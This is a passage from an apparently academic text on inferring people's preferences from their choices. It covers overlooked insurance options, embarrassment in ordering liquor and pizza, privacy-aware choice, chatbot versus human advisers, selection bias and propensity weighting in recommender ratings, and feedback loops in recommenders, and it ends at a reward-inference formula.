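The popularity of the $200 deductible is the clearest sign that households overlooked options. The insurer charged the same amount to lower the deductible from $250 to $200 as to lower it from $200 to $100. Anyone willing to pay that amount to save $50 on a claim should be even more willing to pay it again to save another $100. A household that considered all three should therefore choose $100 or $250, depending on its claim risk and how cautious it is. Yet 15.2 per cent chose $200, more than the 14.8 per cent who chose $100 or $250.

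The logit and similar models can't explain this pattern if everyone considered every option, because in them an option that is always worse than one of two others can't be more popular than both combined. The pattern is easy to explain if some households never considered $100 or $250. An agent who recommended $200 could also have produced it, even if the customer knew about all five deductibles.

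Barseghyan and colleagues estimate that at least 76 per cent of households overlooked at least one deductible, and at least 11 per cent overlooked two. They reason that anyone who considers every deductible chooses the best one for them. Suppose the $1,000 deductible is best for 20 per cent of households, but only 5 per cent choose it. If a quarter of households considered every deductible, a quarter of that 20 per cent would choose $1,000, which is the full 5 per cent. So at most a quarter of households can have considered every deductible.

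This calculation also assumes that the number of options a household considers doesn't depend on how cautious it is. If the number does depend on caution, households for which $1,000 is best could be unusually likely to overlook options, and more than a quarter of all households could have considered every option. The 76 per cent also depends on the model of risk aversion being right. Only 16.7 per cent of households chose a deductible that no plausible level of caution would explain under that model. The rest of the evidence comes from comparing groups. Households that pay higher premiums and have fewer accidents should choose high deductibles more often, but in some comparisons they chose them less often.

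### A single estimate or a range

Expedia's experiment produced single estimates and may have done its users little harm. In Greminger's simulation, Expedia's usual order led to only 1.8 per cent more bookings than a random list and was worth about $2.15 more to each user who booked. A site with a better ranking would give up more by randomizing. The experiment also has to be done in advance, so it can't help a learner who has only old records.

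The method for deductibles works with old records, and its range is enough for some decisions. If an insurer charged $50 above the average loss to remove the 10 per cent risk of losing $1,000, a household with average risk aversion would accept, because its risk premium is at least $62. If the insurer charged $150 above the average loss, the range wouldn't show whether the household would accept. The range also doesn't show how cautious any particular household is, which a personalized system would need.

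Other kinds of data can narrow the range without an experiment. Barseghyan and colleagues cite studies that used web-browsing records of which online bookshops people visited, or surveys of which brands they knew. Another study, of computer buyers, assumed that advertising affects which computers people know about but not how much they like them. Under that assumption, if a computer sells better where it is advertised more, the difference shows how many people would have bought it had they known about it. That inference fails if advertising also makes the computer more attractive.

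The minimum-size assumption is much weaker when there are many options. In simulations with 101 deductibles, Barseghyan and colleagues found a far wider range of possible preferences when they assumed that people considered at least 10 than when they assumed at least 90. If a learner knew only that each Expedia user had considered at least two of 27 hotels, a booking would show only that the hotel wasn't the user's least favourite.

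## Liquor and pizza ordered with and without a clerk

Even customers who have noticed every option may avoid the one they like best if they would be embarrassed to ask a clerk for it. In *The Effect of Social Interaction on Economic Transactions*, Goldfarb, McDevitt and colleagues (2014) compared what customers bought with and without a clerk at two businesses that took the clerk out of part of the transaction.

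### Seven pairs of Swedish towns

Systembolaget, Sweden's state-owned alcohol retailer, is the only shop where people can buy wine, spirits and strong beer. Until 1989, its customers had to ask a clerk, who fetched the bottles from a storeroom. To learn how self-service would affect sales, the company chose 14 fairly isolated towns with one shop each. It matched them into seven pairs with similar populations, economies and alcohol sales, then picked one shop in each pair at random and converted it to self-service between 1991 and 1995. The other seven kept the counter. Prices and the range of products did not change with the format.

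Goldfarb and colleagues reasoned that if customers dislike attempting a foreign name in front of a clerk, self-service should help products with difficult names the most. They counted a name as difficult if Systembolaget's printed menu explained how to pronounce it, as it did for 78 per cent of French products and 4 per cent of Swedish ones. In the shops that later converted to self-service, these products made up about 20 per cent of sales in the average category. Self-service raised their share by 1.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 8.4 per cent.

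The direction of this effect is more certain than its size, since estimates with other statistical controls range from 0.8 to 4.4 points. Total sales also rose by about 20 per cent, and customers bought more products of both kinds. The study therefore can't show whether people replaced an easily named drink with the one they had wanted or bought an extra bottle.

### The same households by phone and online

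The second business was a pizza delivery restaurant that took orders by phone and at the counter, and added online ordering in January 2009. Customers chose whether to use the website, so Goldfarb and colleagues compared online and phone orders from the same households. They studied 2,030 households that had ordered at least ten times, including at least once before the site opened and once after.

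Items ordered online had 3 per cent more calories and 14.6 per cent more instructions. A plain large pizza counts as one instruction, a pepperoni pizza as two, and a pizza with pepperoni on one half and sausage on the other as three. When customers phoned again after using the site, they went back to simpler orders with fewer calories. A learner that assumed each household had one fixed set of tastes would blend its online and phone orders and predict neither well.

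### Other explanations

Removing the clerk reduces the risk of embarrassment, but it also lets customers browse the shelves and find bottles they would never have considered at the counter. Browsing should increase sales of obscure products, whatever their names, so Goldfarb and colleagues controlled for how concentrated sales were among a few products and for the share of sales that came from Swedish ones. Products with difficult names still gained. They also gained when the comparison left out French products, and when it included only names of 20 characters or fewer, which are easier to remember.

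However, difficult names gained share only among products that had not been best sellers in the 1980s. Goldfarb and colleagues expected this, because people learn to pronounce the names of popular drinks. The Swedish data make browsing a less likely explanation but don't rule it out, because browsing could produce the same pattern if products with difficult names were less familiar than others with similar sales.

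The pizza data are stronger on this point. The website looked much like the paper menu and had no search tool or recommendations. Coupons came attached to menus, so customers who used one probably had the full list in front of them. They too ordered more calories and gave more instructions online. Customers also didn't ask for new toppings on later phone calls, as we would expect if the site had taught them about those toppings.

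Customers may also avoid a difficult name because the clerk might mishear it and bring the wrong bottle. Goldfarb and colleagues can't rule this out for the liquor shops. It is a poor explanation for the pizza orders, because "double bacon" is easy to say and hard to mishear. Customers ordered double toppings more often online, and double and triple orders of bacon rose more than ten times as much as those of vegetables. Households that had needed to change an order during a phone call were no more likely than others to use the website later.

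The Swedish experiment deals best with the question of who moves to the new format, because each town had only one shop and chance decided which shops converted. Following the same pizza customers removes lasting differences between households, but not differences between evenings. A household might use the website when it wants something elaborate, or when its members are tired, which could make them both less willing to phone and more likely to add extra cheese. Large groups might also find the website easier, but the results were similar for orders of a single item. Among orders for one small pizza, which probably came from people eating alone, online orders still had more instructions but no longer had more calories, so there is better evidence that customers hide fussiness than that they hide appetite.

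Each study is strong where the other is weak, but they support each other only if the same cause produced both results. Fear of mispronouncing a wine and fear of seeming greedy may be different problems. Goldfarb and colleagues think embarrassment is the most likely explanation for both, though they acknowledge that their data can't prove it.

### Value minus a social cost

If embarrassment is the explanation, we can write the worth of a choice as

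worth of choosing j when w is watching = u_j − s_j(w)

where u_j is the value of the product itself and s_j(w) is the social cost of choosing it in front of w. Suppose a shy customer values a French wine at 10 kronor more than its price and an easily named wine at 7 kronor more. Saying the French name to a clerk feels as bad as losing 5 kronor. A confident customer doesn't mind saying it, but values the French wine at only 5 kronor more than its price.

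| | French wine | Easily named wine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy customer at the counter | 10 − 5 = 5 | 7 | Easily named |
| Shy customer in self-service | 10 | 7 | French |
| Confident customer at the counter | 5 | 7 | Easily named |
| Confident customer in self-service | 5 | 7 | Easily named |

Removing the clerk reverses the shy customer's ranking of the two wines but not the confident customer's. At the counter, the two customers always behave alike. If the French wine were 1 krona cheaper, both would still buy the other wine, and if it were 3 kronor cheaper, both would switch. Price changes at the counter can show that the French wine is worth 5 to each customer there, but not whether that is its full value or a value of 10 minus 5 for dealing with the clerk.

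Data from both formats can separate a product's value to the customer from the social discomfort of ordering it, as long as the value stays the same when the format changes. The comparison measures only the discomfort that the change removes. Swedish customers still took their bottles to a cashier, and a delivery driver still brought the pizza. Customers who could hand over a bottle no longer had to pronounce its name, but that wouldn't help much with a product that is embarrassing to be seen buying.

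### Caring about what an observer infers

A company that records every purchase may worry people more than a clerk does. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (Cummings, Echenique and Wierman, 2014) examines what anyone can learn from the choices of a person who cares what an observer concludes from them. In one example, Alice chooses between political blogs, and the observer concludes that she prefers the one she picks to every other blog on the menu. She cares about both which blog she reads and what the observer concludes.

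Cummings and colleagues assume that, for any given blog, she would rather reveal less than more. They also assume that she has a fixed ranking of the blogs, which she would follow if the observer learned the same thing whatever she picked. Any record with one choice per menu is consistent with both assumptions, whatever her ranking of the blogs.

Suppose Alice picks blog b when blog a is also available. The observer concludes that she prefers b to a. If she had picked a, the observer would have concluded the opposite. Neither conclusion reveals more than the other, so the first assumption doesn't determine which choice she should avoid. The second applies only when the observer learns the same thing either way, which never happens here. Alice may therefore prefer blog a but pick blog b because she would rather be seen as a reader of b.

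Each menu also reveals something different, so a choice from one menu doesn't limit her choice from the next. She could pick a over b, b over c and c over a, which no ordinary ranking allows. The observer can't solve this problem by designing better menus. The result also holds if Alice worries about seeming to have something to hide.

An observer can learn from people's choices if they don't know anyone is watching. Cummings and colleagues suggest this is one reason companies and intelligence agencies may prefer not to discuss their monitoring.

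The other solution is to make a stronger assumption, that Alice subtracts a fixed penalty from a blog's value for each comparison that picking it would reveal. Suppose she picks z from a menu of x and z, but switches to x when y is added. Under this assumption, the penalty for revealing that she prefers z to y must be larger than the penalty for revealing that she prefers x to y. Such rankings of penalties can't be circular, so some records of her choices would contradict the model.

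Cummings and colleagues suggest estimating this model from data, but even if some records could contradict a model, the data may not determine Alice's preferences. Suppose she always picks a over b. She may value a at 2 and b at 1 and not care who knows. Or she may value a at 1 and b at 2, but suffer a penalty of 2 whenever she reveals that she prefers something to a. Picking b is then worth 2 − 2 = 0, while picking a is worth 1, so she still picks a. If the penalty for passing over a is the same whatever she picks instead, it affects her choices exactly as liking a more would.

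The observer therefore needs to know something about the penalties, or to see some choices that Alice made unobserved. Goldfarb and colleagues had a little of both, since they specified which products would be awkward to ask for and had sales from shops where customers didn't need to ask.

### Constraint or preference

The working definition of a genuine preference assumes that nobody is watching, so it treats embarrassment as a constraint. One reason to do so is that the embarrassment comes from asking for the wine, not from drinking it. Embarrassment can also affect much more serious choices. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research in which fear of embarrassment led patients to delay seeking help for chest pain, and another study in which patients reported more domestic abuse on an electronic questionnaire than in an interview. It would be wrong to conclude from their silence that these patients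 didn't want help.

Alice's wish to keep her politics private, however, is as much hers as her taste in blogs. If she picks b to protect her privacy, she gets what she wants overall, and a system that showed her a because she "really" prefers it would be overruling her. An audience can also help people keep to their own aims. People eat less when they think others will know how much they ate, and some of them may be glad of it. Someone who orders double bacon only online may be free of an obstacle or may have lost a useful restraint. This question mattered particularly to Systembolaget, because its purpose is to limit the harm from alcohol and self-service raised its sales by a fifth.

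A learner that only has to predict choices doesn't need to decide whether orders placed with or without a clerk better reflect what a person wants. It can model how much the person values an item separately from the social discomfort of ordering it, and subtract the discomfort only when someone is watching. A recommender system does have to decide, and the most useful evidence is probably whether the person would choose to have the clerk there. Someone who would walk to another shop to avoid the clerk treats the clerk as an obstacle, but someone who keeps ordering by phone because it keeps their orders modest does not.

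### Asking a chatbot instead of a person

Recent experiments offer people a similar choice between a human adviser and a chatbot. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In the first, 965 people imagined having a problem such as a large credit card debt. Most preferred to explain it to a human if the cause was beyond their control, such as medical bills, but not if it was embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. In the third, participants described a real problem that embarrassed them, and were paid more for disclosing more. They tried to justify their behaviour 33 per cent of the time when writing to a human and 15 per cent when writing to an AI.

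Shopping experiments found similar results. According to the University of Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business, more than 80 per cent of people who imagined buying diarrhoea medicine preferred an online pharmacy with a clearly non-human chatbot to one with a human pharmacist. People who imagined buying hay fever medicine didn't share this preference. PsyPost's *Why would shoppers prefer chatbots to humans?* describes an experiment in which 595 people discussed their skin with a real chatbot and were more willing to give their email address to it than to a human agent. Mothers in *Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy* (2026) also said they asked AI instead of a Facebook group to avoid judgement.

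Health experiments have found the opposite. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question of whether they ever see or hear things that others don't. Everyone got the same script, but the questioner was a doctor in person, a doctor on a screen or a chatbot. Average willingness to disclose was 4.8 for the doctor in person, 4.2 for the doctor on a screen and 3.9 for the chatbot. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and it would be hard to interpret anyway, because many people in the on-screen doctor group thought they were chatting with a machine. *LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found that a Dutch sample of 1,388 people had less intention to use a chatbot for sensitive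 health topics than for others. The study didn't offer a human alternative, so the same people might have been just as reluctant to ask a person.

The two sets of results are compatible if replacing a human with a chatbot changes both terms of the formula, reducing embarrassment but perhaps also the value of the help. A pharmacist adds little when someone is buying diarrhoea tablets, so embarrassment can determine the choice, whereas someone who hears voices may badly want a doctor. Sussman and Yang found a similar trade-off when they varied how competent the advisers seemed. People moved towards the AI when it appeared more skilled, even without any embarrassment. Choosing the chatbot therefore shows only that the person expects the reduction in embarrassment to outweigh the loss in quality. The designs also differ, because the shoppers chose between two advisers while Alsaad and colleagues'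 participants each rated one. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from imagined situations.

### Knowing that software keeps a record

A chatbot removes the clerk but usually keeps a record. According to So, an AI adviser loses its appeal if clients think a human will eventually read what they wrote. Yet *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that ChatGPT users often discuss sensitive subjects with it despite clear reservations about its privacy.

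In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to being tracked by building a music player and analysing how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs, so only the instructions differed. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the second group 6.4, although nothing suggests that their tastes differed.

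Half of the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end. They gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others, skipped more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of all participants said they do such things on real services. Some said they ignore songs they like so that the service won't recommend too many similar ones, which a learner would record as indifference or dislike.

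These listeners were steering the algorithm, and their extra likes may have made the record more informative. There is less evidence that people become more guarded. *The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI*, a researcher's article in Tech Policy Press, reports that some participants posted less and expressed fewer emotions once they knew a study was monitoring their social media. In *I, Robot?* (2025), a person who speaks through a communication device describes avoiding certain words and phrases after the device began to log conversations, even when talking to a close friend.

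Cen and colleagues logged everyone, so their experiment can't show what people would do without a log. A service could test this by telling randomly chosen users that it will count their choices only as part of a group total, and then doing so. Comparing that group's total with everyone else's would show how much the log changes choices, without recording what any one person in the group chose.

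## Song ratings and recommenders that learn from their own suggestions

The listeners in the music-player experiment used their ratings to steer an algorithm. On an ordinary music service, people also decide which songs to rate, and the service decides which songs they hear. Both decisions depend on taste, so the ratings a learner receives differ from the ratings people would give if they rated every song.

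### Songs people chose and songs drawn at random

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) measured this difference among users of LaunchCast, Yahoo! Music's internet radio service. The study ran in August and September 2006. Users could give the current song one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what their personal station played next. Study participants also rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, and could listen to a 30-second clip of each. The main comparison covers 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten songs in normal use.

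Four- and five-star ratings were many times less common for the random songs than for the songs people had chosen to rate. In about 1,700 cases, someone rated the same song both by choice and as a random song, and the two ratings agreed well, so the difference wasn't just due to participants being stricter in the study.

Marlin and colleagues used 400 participants' ratings of randomly chosen songs to estimate how likely a rating was to appear in LaunchCast's records for each number of stars a user would give a song.

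| Stars the user would give | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rating is on record | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |

A five-star song was thus about 16 times as likely as a one-star song to have a rating on record. When asked how often they rated songs they heard, 94 per cent of participants answered "very often" for songs they loved, and 78 per cent did so for songs they hated. If these answers are accurate, they suggest that ratings of hated songs were rare mainly because the station seldom played them.

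A learner that ignores this selection makes large errors. Marlin and colleagues trained one on the ratings people had chosen to give, and its predictions for the random songs were wrong by 1.21 stars on average. A learner that used the chances in the table was wrong by only 0.71. When the learner had to estimate the chances itself, starting from those figures, its error was smaller than the first learner's but still far above 0.71. It tended to converge on a solution in which almost every missing rating was two stars.

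### Weighting each rating by its chance of appearing

The chance that a service shows a given item to a given person, or that the person rates it, is the item's *propensity*. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, correct for selection by dividing each recorded value by its propensity:

estimated average = (1/N) × sum over rated items of (value / propensity)

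Here N is the number of items, rated or not. Suppose a user likes 50 of 100 songs, and rates 80 per cent of the songs they like and 20 per cent of those they dislike. The record then holds 40 favourable ratings and 10 unfavourable ones, so 80 per cent of the ratings are favourable. Each favourable rating gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each unfavourable one a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. The weighted totals are 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable, which restores the true share of 50 per cent.

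The same formula can estimate a recommender's accuracy, with the prediction errors as the values. Schnabel and colleagues tested this on a complete table of film ratings, which they made by filling the gaps in a real one. They revealed only 5 per cent of the ratings, most of them high, and compared two sets of predictions. One set had five stars for some one-star films, and the other had five stars for the same number of four-star films.

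| | One-star films mistaken for five | Four-star films mistaken for five |
|---|---|---|
| True average error | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| Plain average over the revealed ratings | 0.011 | 0.173 |
| Weighted average | 0.102 | 0.026 |

The plain average makes the worse predictions look better because the revealed ratings include so few one-star films. A developer who compares recommenders on ratings held back from the same record can therefore choose the wrong one.

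In the film test, Schnabel and colleagues knew the propensities because they had set them. When users decide what to rate, the learner has to estimate the propensities, and it can't do so from the recorded ratings alone. A record of 40 favourable ratings and 10 unfavourable ones could come from a user who likes 80 of 100 songs and rates half of everything, or from one who likes fewer songs but is more likely to rate the ones they like. For the Yahoo! songs, Schnabel and colleagues estimated the propensities with the help of a small sample of random ratings, as Marlin and colleagues had done. They also built a mock online shop where 290 people looked for a coat, then rated 24 coats they had explored and 16 drawn at random. Here they estimated propensities from features such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour. This method requires no random ratings, but it assumes that, once the features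 are known, whether someone rates a coat doesn't depend on how much they like it.

Weighting reduced the average error on randomly drawn items from 1.15 to 0.81 stars for the songs, but only from 0.92 to 0.86 for the coats.

### Rare items and items never shown

The weights become unreliable when some propensities are very small. Suppose the user dislikes 50 of 100 songs but rates only 2 per cent of the songs they dislike, so that each unfavourable rating counts as 50 songs. The estimated number of disliked songs will be right on average. But 36 per cent of the time the user will rate none of the songs they dislike, and the estimate will be zero. Another 37 per cent of the time they will rate exactly one, and the estimate will be 50. Otherwise the estimate will be 100 or more, although there are only 100 songs.

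Schnabel and colleagues note that deliberately overestimating small propensities can help. If the learner used 10 per cent instead of 2, each unfavourable rating would count as 10 songs. The estimate would then average 10 instead of 50, but it would vary much less, and its typical error would fall from about 49 songs to about 41. The badly biased estimate is slightly better here, though neither is much use. The learner could also divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of songs. That keeps the estimated share between 0 and 100 per cent, but a record without unfavourable ratings would still imply that the user likes everything.

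Weighting can't make up for ratings that the user never had a chance to give. If the service never plays 20 of the 100 songs, there are no ratings of them to weight. Suppose weighting correctly shows that the user likes 40 of the other 80. The user may like anywhere from 40 to 60 of the 100, and more data of the same kind won't narrow this range. Schnabel and colleagues therefore assume that every propensity is above zero. A service can ensure this by occasionally showing people items at random.

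### Random videos in a working feed

In the spring of 2022, the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou randomly selected some requests for new videos and replaced one video in each list with another drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. It released the results as a dataset called KuaiRand. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the random insertions with the ordinary feed for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, users watched 34 per cent of a video's length when it appeared in the ordinary feed and 13 per cent when it was inserted at random.

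Since the users and videos were the same, the gap must come from which users saw which videos, how often and in what circumstances. A learner that treated the ordinary figure as a measure of these videos' general appeal would overstate that appeal by a factor of about two and a half. The ranking of categories was more reliable. Seven of the top ten categories in the ordinary feed were also in the top ten for random insertions.

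Zhang, Lu and colleagues also used nine days of random insertions to estimate a separate correction for each category, then applied these corrections to the ordinary feed of the following eight days. The average error was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 when they used one correction for all categories. The analysis covers only users who returned and videos that kept appearing in both the random insertions and the ordinary feed, so it doesn't show how to correct for the rest. In the main comparison, almost 1,800 further videos reached these users only as random insertions, so weighting the ordinary feed could not have provided any information about them.

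Kuaishou has since made random insertion a permanent part of its system, according to *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their recommender, also called ConAlign, combines a model trained on the ordinary feed with a second model trained on random insertions. The second model builds on what the first has learned, but training pulls the second towards the first only on examples where the first predicts better. They compared ConAlign with a standard recommender, with and without propensity weighting, on items shown at random. The table shows how well each one ranks items a user liked above items the same user didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

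| | No weighting | Propensity weighting | ConAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coats | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.686 |
| Yahoo! songs | 0.646 | 0.644 | 0.684 |
| Kuaishou videos | 0.562 | 0.542 | 0.637 |

Weighting helped slightly with the coats, made almost no difference to the songs and made the video rankings worse. This seems to conflict with the large improvement that Schnabel and colleagues found for the same songs. One likely reason is that they measured errors in predicted stars. If a learner predicts too many stars for every song, weighting can remove most of the error without changing the order in which songs are recommended. ConAlign had an advantage because it learned directly from random ratings. This suggests that a service able to collect such ratings should train on them as well as use them to calculate weights.

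In a live test on a tenth of Kuaishou's traffic, ConAlign raised the number of daily users by 0.07 per cent and the number of videos watched to the end by 0.28 per cent. The number of categories in which users showed a clear interest rose by 0.1 per cent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues consider gains of this size valuable in a mature system. But the test compared whole recommenders, so it doesn't show how much the random videos contributed.

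### A recommender trained on its own suggestions

Random exposure matters more when a service retrains on choices that its earlier suggestions influenced. Suppose a listener likes folk and jazz equally and plays half of the suggested songs in each genre. By chance, the first 100 suggestions include 60 folk songs and 40 jazz songs, so the listener plays 30 folk songs and 20 jazz songs. The service retrains on these plays and infers a preference for folk. It then suggests genres in proportion to the squares of their plays, which strongly favours the apparent favourite. The next 100 suggestions include 69 folk songs, and the cycle repeats.

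| | Folk songs suggested | Jazz songs suggested | Folk plays | Jazz plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 60 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Second round | 69 | 31 | 35 | 15 |
| Third round | 84 | 16 | 42 | 8 |
| Fourth round | 96 | 4 | 48 | 2 |

The listener plays 50 songs in every round, so a service that tracks only total plays would not detect a problem. Dividing each genre's plays by its suggestions would show that the listener likes both genres equally, but by the fourth round the estimate for jazz is based on just two plays.

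The suggestions narrow because the service relies too heavily on what it has learned so far. Retraining alone would not narrow them. If the service suggested genres in direct proportion to their plays, the split would stay at 60 to 40, which is wrong but no worse than before.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop for communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items arrived at each step, and every user chose one item. Users knew nearly all of an item's value to them before choosing, but were also more likely to pick items near the top of the list. The simulation compared four common types of recommender with random suggestions and with an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes. One of the four suggested the most popular items, and another suggested items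 that a user's friends had chosen.

Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much their choices overlapped:

overlap = items that both users chose / items that at least one of them chose

Some overlap is desirable, because similar people like similar things, so the baseline was the overlap under the ideal recommender. When the recommenders trained only once, users' choices became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. When the recommenders retrained at every step, all four types made users' choices more alike than the ideal recommender did. The excess grew with each cycle, but users got no more value from their choices. Users whose choices became most like those of their nearest neighbour tended to get the least value.

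Tastes never changed in the simulation, so the extra similarity came entirely from the suggestions. Inferring preferences directly from the choices would wrongly suggest that people's tastes were converging. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make users less alike and increase the value they got. The simulated users always had to choose something, though, and could not leave when the suggestions became dull, as real users can.

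*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a newer simulation using data from online retail and music streaming, explains how a study can miss the narrowing. At the end of the run, users who relied more on recommendations sometimes seemed to consume a wider variety of items than those who relied less. But over time, with users' reliance held fixed, the variety each person consumed fell under every recommender.

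*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix subscribers between February and April 2025. For 60 days, one group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made. The improvements moved recommendations and viewing away from the most popular 5 per cent of titles, mostly towards moderately popular ones. A standard index of concentration fell by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and 1.2 per cent for plays. Subscribers who received the improvements also watched 0.37 per cent more hours and played 1.2 per cent more distinct titles.

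Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender suggests popular titles when it has too little data to tell who would like the others. With the same data, a better algorithm can match less popular titles to viewers, so it suggests popular ones less often. The least popular half of the catalogue hardly gained, presumably because even the improved recommender had too little data on those titles.

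The experiment shows that concentration can fall while a recommender keeps learning from its own audience. It doesn't rule out the loop that Chaney and colleagues simulated, because both groups received personalized recommendations throughout, and the concentration index measures how viewing is spread across titles, not how varied each person's viewing is. Whether the loop narrows what people see seems to depend on how the service handles items it has little data on.

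### Menus that depend on taste

A user rates one item at a time but chooses what to play from a screen of items. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes two ways earlier recommendations bias such choices. A service may show some items more often than others, and may show some beside stronger competitors. Dividing plays by exposures corrects only for the first bias. Models of choice from a menu, such as the logit, can reduce both.

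The logit still fails if the menu depends on the person's taste. In the pet example, the fish seemed to make dogs more appealing because dog people were offered the fish more often. Tomlinson and colleagues showed in 2021 that weighting can correct this too, if each choice is weighted by the inverse of the probability that this person would get this menu. The calculation below uses 400 people.

| | Cat people | Dog people | Share who choose a dog |
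|---|---|---|---|
| Offered two animals | 75 | 75 | 50% |
| The same people, weighted | 75 × 4/3 = 100 | 75 × 4 = 300 | 62.5% |
| Offered three animals | 25 | 225 | 70% |
| The same people, weighted | 25 × 4 = 100 | 225 × 4/3 = 300 | 62.5% |

Weighting gives both menus the same mixture of people, and the apparent effect of the fish disappears. It requires knowing the traits that determined each person's menu, but not who is a cat person. The company that runs a recommender can identify those traits, because it knows what information its algorithm used. They are much harder to identify when people assembled their own menus by browsing. Another correction includes people's traits in the model of their preferences. It works only if those traits account for all the differences in taste that matter, which Tomlinson and colleagues consider a harder condition to meet.

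These corrections change how we interpret some choices that look irrational. In *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019) found that the ratio assumption clearly failed in the two San Francisco travel surveys. They proposed a model in which each option can raise or lower the appeal of the others. In the commuting survey, of 1,661 commuters who could drive alone, share a car or take public transport, 72 per cent drove alone. Of 829 who could also cycle, 83 per cent drove alone, as if the chance to cycle made driving more attractive.

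The people who prepared the surveys inferred each traveller's options from that person's circumstances, listing walking, for example, only for trips of less than four miles. Commuters who could cycle therefore differed from those who could not, and may have had other reasons to drive. The correction for travellers' traits described in the first section is more convincing for shopping trips than for commuting, where the influence of the other options remained close to statistical significance.

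Tomlinson and colleagues also prove that if menus depend on taste, a population of consistent people can produce any pattern of choices. Without information about the people choosing, a learner therefore can't tell whether the menus changed their preferences or were determined by them.

Their analysis of Expedia bookings shows how this can distort estimates of how much people care about price. When they weighted each list of hotels using details of the search, such as the number of children in the party, a high price appeared to put people off much less. Expedia already showed people hotels that suited them in other respects, so they often picked the cheapest, and an uncorrected learner would overstate how much they cared about price. After the correction, the other hotels on the list still had some influence on people's choices. Tomlinson and colleagues had no choices from randomly assembled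 lists to check these estimates against, and the search details probably don't capture everything that determined the lists.

When a learner knows nothing about the people, the menus they were shown can provide clues to their tastes. If a service offers one person romances and another dramas, it has probably already learned something about what each likes. Tomlinson and colleagues grouped online shoppers by the products they had viewed and fitted a separate logit model to each group. This explained purchases better than a model that formed groups from the purchases alone. But the method works only for people already in the record, and it would repeat any mistake the service made in guessing their tastes.

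### When exposure changes taste

All these corrections assume that each person has a fixed taste. Suppose instead that a listener would play 30 per cent of jazz songs today but 50 per cent after a month of hearing jazz every day. Testing the listener with randomly chosen songs would correctly give estimates of 30 per cent now and 50 per cent later. The working definition of a genuine preference doesn't determine which estimate to use, because it specifies the conditions at the moment of choice but not what the person had heard before.

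But a rise in plays doesn't prove that taste has changed. Chaney and colleagues divide an item's value into a part the user knows beforehand and a part the user discovers only by trying it. A listener who has heard little jazz may find it better than expected and play more of it without any change in taste. Plays may also rise because the recommender has learned which jazz songs this listener likes.

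*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which these explanations are hard to separate. In the spring of 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform tried to reduce late-night use with short videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked these reminders higher for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, stopping once a user had been shown one. About 18 per cent of this group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

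Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week and total use by 2.18 per cent. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos, so it had little chance to learn that these people liked them. The campaign produced the missing evidence, and the recommender then suggested more such videos.

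On this account, the campaign revealed a taste that already existed. This is plausible, because each user got at most one boosted video of less than 30 seconds, which seems too little to create a lasting taste. But users who went on to see more celebrity videos may have come to like them more, and a recommender would respond to a new taste in the same way as to an existing one it had just discovered.

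A service could test for this by showing some randomly chosen users more jazz for a month without letting the recommender learn from their responses. It would then offer them and a control group the same randomly chosen songs. If the first group played more jazz, the extra exposure must have changed what they choose, since the recommender would have treated both groups alike. But the test wouldn't show whether they had acquired a new taste or discovered one they already had.

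## Robots that assume the wrong set of options

A recommender can look up which songs or videos it showed someone, but a robot that learns by watching people rarely has a record of their options, so it has to assume what else they could have done. *Reward inference* means working out what a person values from their behaviour and expressing it as a numerical reward. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what a robot infers when it is wrong about the person's options.

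The robot assumes that people usually pick the option with the highest reward but sometimes pick a worse one:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β × r_θ(c)) / sum of exp(β × r_θ(c′)) over all options c′ in C

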